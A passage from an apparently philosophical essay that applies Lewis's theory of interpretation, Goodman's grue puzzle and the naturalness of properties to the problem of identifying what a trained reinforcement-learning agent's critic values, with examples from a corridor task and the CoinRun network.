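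| Perverse | probability 0.01, desirability 0 | probability 0.99, desirability 10 |

The order has a desirability of 9.9 under both interpretations, so both predict that she will place it. No experiment can show which interpretation is right, because the two worlds always look the same to her.

The same problem arises for a critic whose only input is images. It gives the same estimate to a coin and to a yellow disc that produces exactly the same pixels, so its responses can't show which one it values. One can reasonably reply that an agent's values only need to be determinate as far as the agent can tell things apart, but this gives up the distinction between valuing the coin and valuing the disc, which a designer may care about a great deal.

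An agent may also respond stably to something it values only as a means. In the corridor, the key adds 8.1 whether or not there is a gem. To find out whether the agent values the key for its own sake, we would have to make keys useless and let the critic learn. If the key's term then persists, the agent may care about keys, or it may just be slow to update its forecast.

### Grue and natural properties

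Lewis's solution was that some properties are better candidates for being valued than others. The background is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we expect emeralds first examined after 2050 to be green rather than blue.

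The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't set it apart from "green". Define "bleen" in the same way as "grue", but with the colours exchanged. A green thing is then one that is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Switching between these vocabularies is an invertible change of coordinates, like the one from "admired" to "match".

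If every class of things shares a property, there are far too many properties. Lewis writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, that they "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". He therefore holds that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. When two interpretations fit a person equally well, the one with the more natural properties is to that extent better. So we should credit people with a basic desire for long life, rather than a basic desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, for a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

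Evidence can defeat this presumption. Someone could decide to care about grue things, but they would have to do or think something that fits badly with the ordinary interpretation. Otherwise, they count as caring about the natural property.

Requiring coordinates to be natural would also rule out the trick of using $V$ itself as the only coordinate. Lewis discusses the same trick for laws of nature. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory then reduces to the axiom "everything is $F$". Lewis avoids this by comparing the simplicity of theories only after stating them in terms of natural properties.

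In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson separates two roles that Lewis gave to natural properties. They are the fundamental properties in physics, and they are the properties we can reasonably generalise about from a few cases. Colours, for example, are easy to generalise about but far from fundamental. Weatherson argues that the second role is the one that matters for what people think and mean. If so, which properties count as natural for this purpose depends on what it is reasonable to infer, and physics alone can't settle it.

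Schwarz doubts that naturalness does much to rule out perverse readings of what an agent wants. Another of Lewis's examples is a reading on which Mary wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering soup will get her one. Mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup. We reject this reading because people don't generally have a basic desire for mud, and Schwarz thinks such assumptions about people may be enough to exclude most perverse readings. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* likewise proposes rebuilding Lewis's other accounts without perfectly natural properties.

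This is a serious difficulty when the agent is a trained network. We may assume that Mary's basic desires resemble ours, but we can't assume the same of an artificial agent, because that is what we want to find out. The 2020 CoinRun network, for example, learned a feature that responded both to coins and to a white square in the corner of the screen, a combination that is unnatural by our standards.

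Lewis has an answer to some of this. The presumption is part of what we mean when we say that an agent cares about one thing and not another. It isn't a prediction that agents usually care about natural things, so an odd case doesn't refute it. Without some such presumption, no interpretation would be correct. The network's odd feature could defeat the presumption because there was positive evidence for that feature.

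Used in this way, naturalness supplements experiments. "Coins" and "the end of the level" are both natural enough, so we must move the coin to decide between them. No test can decide between "coins" and "coins in the levels we have tested, walls in all the others", because every new test adds its level to the tested ones. We can only prefer "coins" by default, as the more natural description. If a critic responds only to the agent's distance from the coin, naturalness doesn't favour that distance over the positions of the agent and the coin, since all three are ordinary spatial quantities.
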